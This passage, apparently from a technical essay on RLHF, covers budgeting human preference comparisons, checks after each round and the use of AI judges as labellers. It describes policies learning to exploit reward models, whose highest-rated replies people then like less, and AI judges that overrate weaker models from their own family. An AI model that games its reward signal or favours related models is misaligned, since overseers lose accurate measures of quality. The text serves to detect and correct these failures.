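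If collecting feedback in rounds meant that a given gain took a tenth as many comparisons, the budget would change only slightly. At $1 per comparison, the developer should buy about 14,500 comparisons instead of 16,000, and would get the gain that otherwise takes 145,000. The net benefit would rise by about $35,000, so rounds would be worthwhile if the additional training runs and delays cost less than that.

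All three experiments used a reward model in place of people. The results show that a developer can learn a fixed set of preferences with fewer answers, but they can't show how real raters would react to replies that a policy has learned to make appealing.

### Checks after each batch

A developer who collects in rounds can use each one to test the last. The following procedure combines the results above:

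1. Train several reward models on all the comparisons so far.
2. Optimise the original model against them, and save versions at several divergences.
3. Ask people to compare each version's replies with those of the previous round's policy, and choose the version they like best.
4. Ask different people to judge the chosen version again on new prompts.
5. Compare their verdict with the reward models' predictions.
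6. Estimate what another batch would add, and buy it if that exceeds the cost of the comparisons, the training and the checks.

The fourth step is necessary because the third selects a winner, and part of the winner's lead will be due to luck. The people in the fourth step should not have supplied training labels, and some of them should see a differently worded question. After recording the result, the developer can add these comparisons to the training data. Li and Yan recommend this kind of comparison, between the current policy and the previous one.

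Suppose people prefer the new policy's replies in 58 percent of 400 comparisons. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the new policy is probably better. If the reward models predicted 75 percent, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the observed and predicted rates into reward differences of about 0.32 and 1.10. The measured improvement was therefore less than a third of the predicted one.

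Such a gap is not alarming in itself, because optimisation favours replies that the reward model overrates. It is more worrying if it widens from one round to the next or if people start to prefer the old replies. The developer should also check the replies with the highest predicted rewards separately, because Wolf and colleagues found that average predicted and true rewards could look well matched while their distributions still differed, especially after strong optimisation.

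Disagreement among the reward models gives an earlier and cheaper warning, since it requires no human answers. If their predictions differ much more for the new policy's replies than for the original model's, the policy has probably moved beyond what the comparisons cover. But models that learned from the same answers can agree and all be wrong. The models don't all have to be large. Asghari and colleagues used 100 variants, which made their reward model less than 5 percent bigger. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty from only the last layer, about 512 parameters, of a single reward model.

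| Result of the checks | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the new replies, but by less than predicted | Ordinary overrating of the winner | Keep the new policy and correct the forecast |
| People prefer the old replies, and the reward models disagree | The policy has moved beyond the data | Reduce K and buy comparisons of the new replies |
| People prefer the old replies, but the reward models all favour the new ones | The models have learned the same mistake | Reduce K, look for a pattern such as length, and buy comparisons that test it |
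| Raters prefer the new replies, but users or specialists object | A shared error or a missing attribute | Change the question before buying more answers |

These checks are good at catching failures but can't show exactly when to stop. In the budget example, going from 14,000 to 16,000 comparisons raises the value of the gain by only 0.7 percent, and 400 judgements are too few to detect that. A developer who stopped after the first batch without a visible improvement would often stop too soon. The decision to stop buying comparisons should therefore rest on the fitted curve, which uses the results of all the rounds, but a clear fall in people's judgements should override it.

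### When to reopen the questions

A decision to stop asking holds only for the options, prices and people it was based on. A new base model, a larger divergence budget or a new kind of prompt changes the developer's options, much as the fourth flat changed the tenant's. Each leads to replies that nobody has compared, so the developer needs to run new checks before release and collect more comparisons if the checks go badly.

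Changes in cost or value can also justify asking more questions. A developer who stopped at 16,000 comparisons should continue to about 145,000 if the price per comparison drops from $1 to $0.10. The same is true if the product reaches ten times as many users and the gain becomes ten times as valuable.

The most important reason to ask again may be one that the developer didn't anticipate, so people need a way to object without waiting for a question. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared prompted and unprompted feedback in virtual reality. Forty-four people sorted crates next to a robot that carried the crates, and rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether it kept enough distance from others. One group answered a prompt after every third crate, and the other could press a button to give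 feedback at any time.

| | Scheduled prompts | Feedback at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

People who chose when to give feedback gave fewer answers, but their answers were much closer than those given to scheduled prompts to how safe people said they had felt. The two groups reported similar mental effort. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. The robots also always stopped before a collision, so people may have felt obliged to call the distance "sufficient".

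However, a lack of feedback doesn't show approval, and the analysis leaves out four other participants who gave none. A developer therefore needs both scheduled checks on a random sample of replies, to measure how common a problem is, and an open channel for complaints, to reveal problems that the scheduled question doesn't cover. Several complaints about something that no comparison has tested, such as the safety of flat D, should reopen the questions even if the reward models agree and the budget is spent. The next step is to add that attribute to what people judge.

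### Labels from AI models

Even at one cent each, labels from AI models are cheap enough that the budget formula gives an optimum of about 1.3 million of them. The predicted gain is worth $376,000, compared with $311,000 for human labels at $1 each. The AI estimate assumes that the model's mistakes are random, because more labels can't remove an error that they all share.

More rounds of labeling don't reduce the gap between an AI judge's preferences and people's. Kim and colleagues note that if the source of labels departs from people's preferences, the policy converges to the source's preferences. Each new batch only brings the reward model closer to the judge.

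That distance can be large. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, the five best judges' agreement was 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote among such judges can look convincing even when they all make the same mistake.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading AI judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones on one standard test. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as different versions of Google's Gemini did. Adding five open-weight judges raised the figure to 3.8 because the two groups made different mistakes, even though the added judges were individually less accurate. A cheaper type of judge doesn't necessarily add such variety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two specialised judging models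 made many of the same errors as general language models.

A judge related to the policy is a particular risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that AI judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake, and that they most overrate weaker models from their own company or family. A developer who uses one model family for both the policy and the labels is therefore likely to miss errors that the policy and the judge share.

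Human labels on a random sample can correct an AI judge's average verdict. Suppose the AI prefers the new policy's replies in 62 percent of a very large number of comparisons. In a random sample that people also judge, the AI prefers them 62 percent of the time and people 56 percent, so the developer subtracts 6 points from the AI's overall figure. If the AI and the people agree on 80 percent of individual comparisons, this method needs about 20 percent fewer human judgements than using people alone for the same precision, or about 35 percent fewer if the AI's verdicts are given the best weight. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the difference in price between AI and human judgements might suggest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a general method for calculating how many human labels such a combination needs.

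The correction fixes the overall win rate but not the individual labels, so a reward model trained on those labels still learns the AI's errors. *JABER* (2026) addresses individual labels by tracking two possibilities whenever judges agree: that the label is correct, and that the judges share a bias. If a shared bias is still plausible, another judgement of the same kind adds little confidence.

Before replacing human raters entirely with an AI, a developer can use the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the AI or that rater better matches the remaining raters. The AI passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons. An AI that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more rater of the same kind, but if all the raters prefer longer replies, an AI with the same preference will pass easily.

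How to divide labelling between humans and AI depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a well-defined task with low stakes, a developer can buy AI labels in bulk and spend perhaps $400 per round on 400 human comparisons of the optimised policy's replies. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* advises against relying on AI ratings alone in areas such as safety and mental health, where expert judgement is the standard the AI has to meet. In those areas, the money saved on routine labels is better spent on specialists with time to examine the replies that the reward model rates highest.
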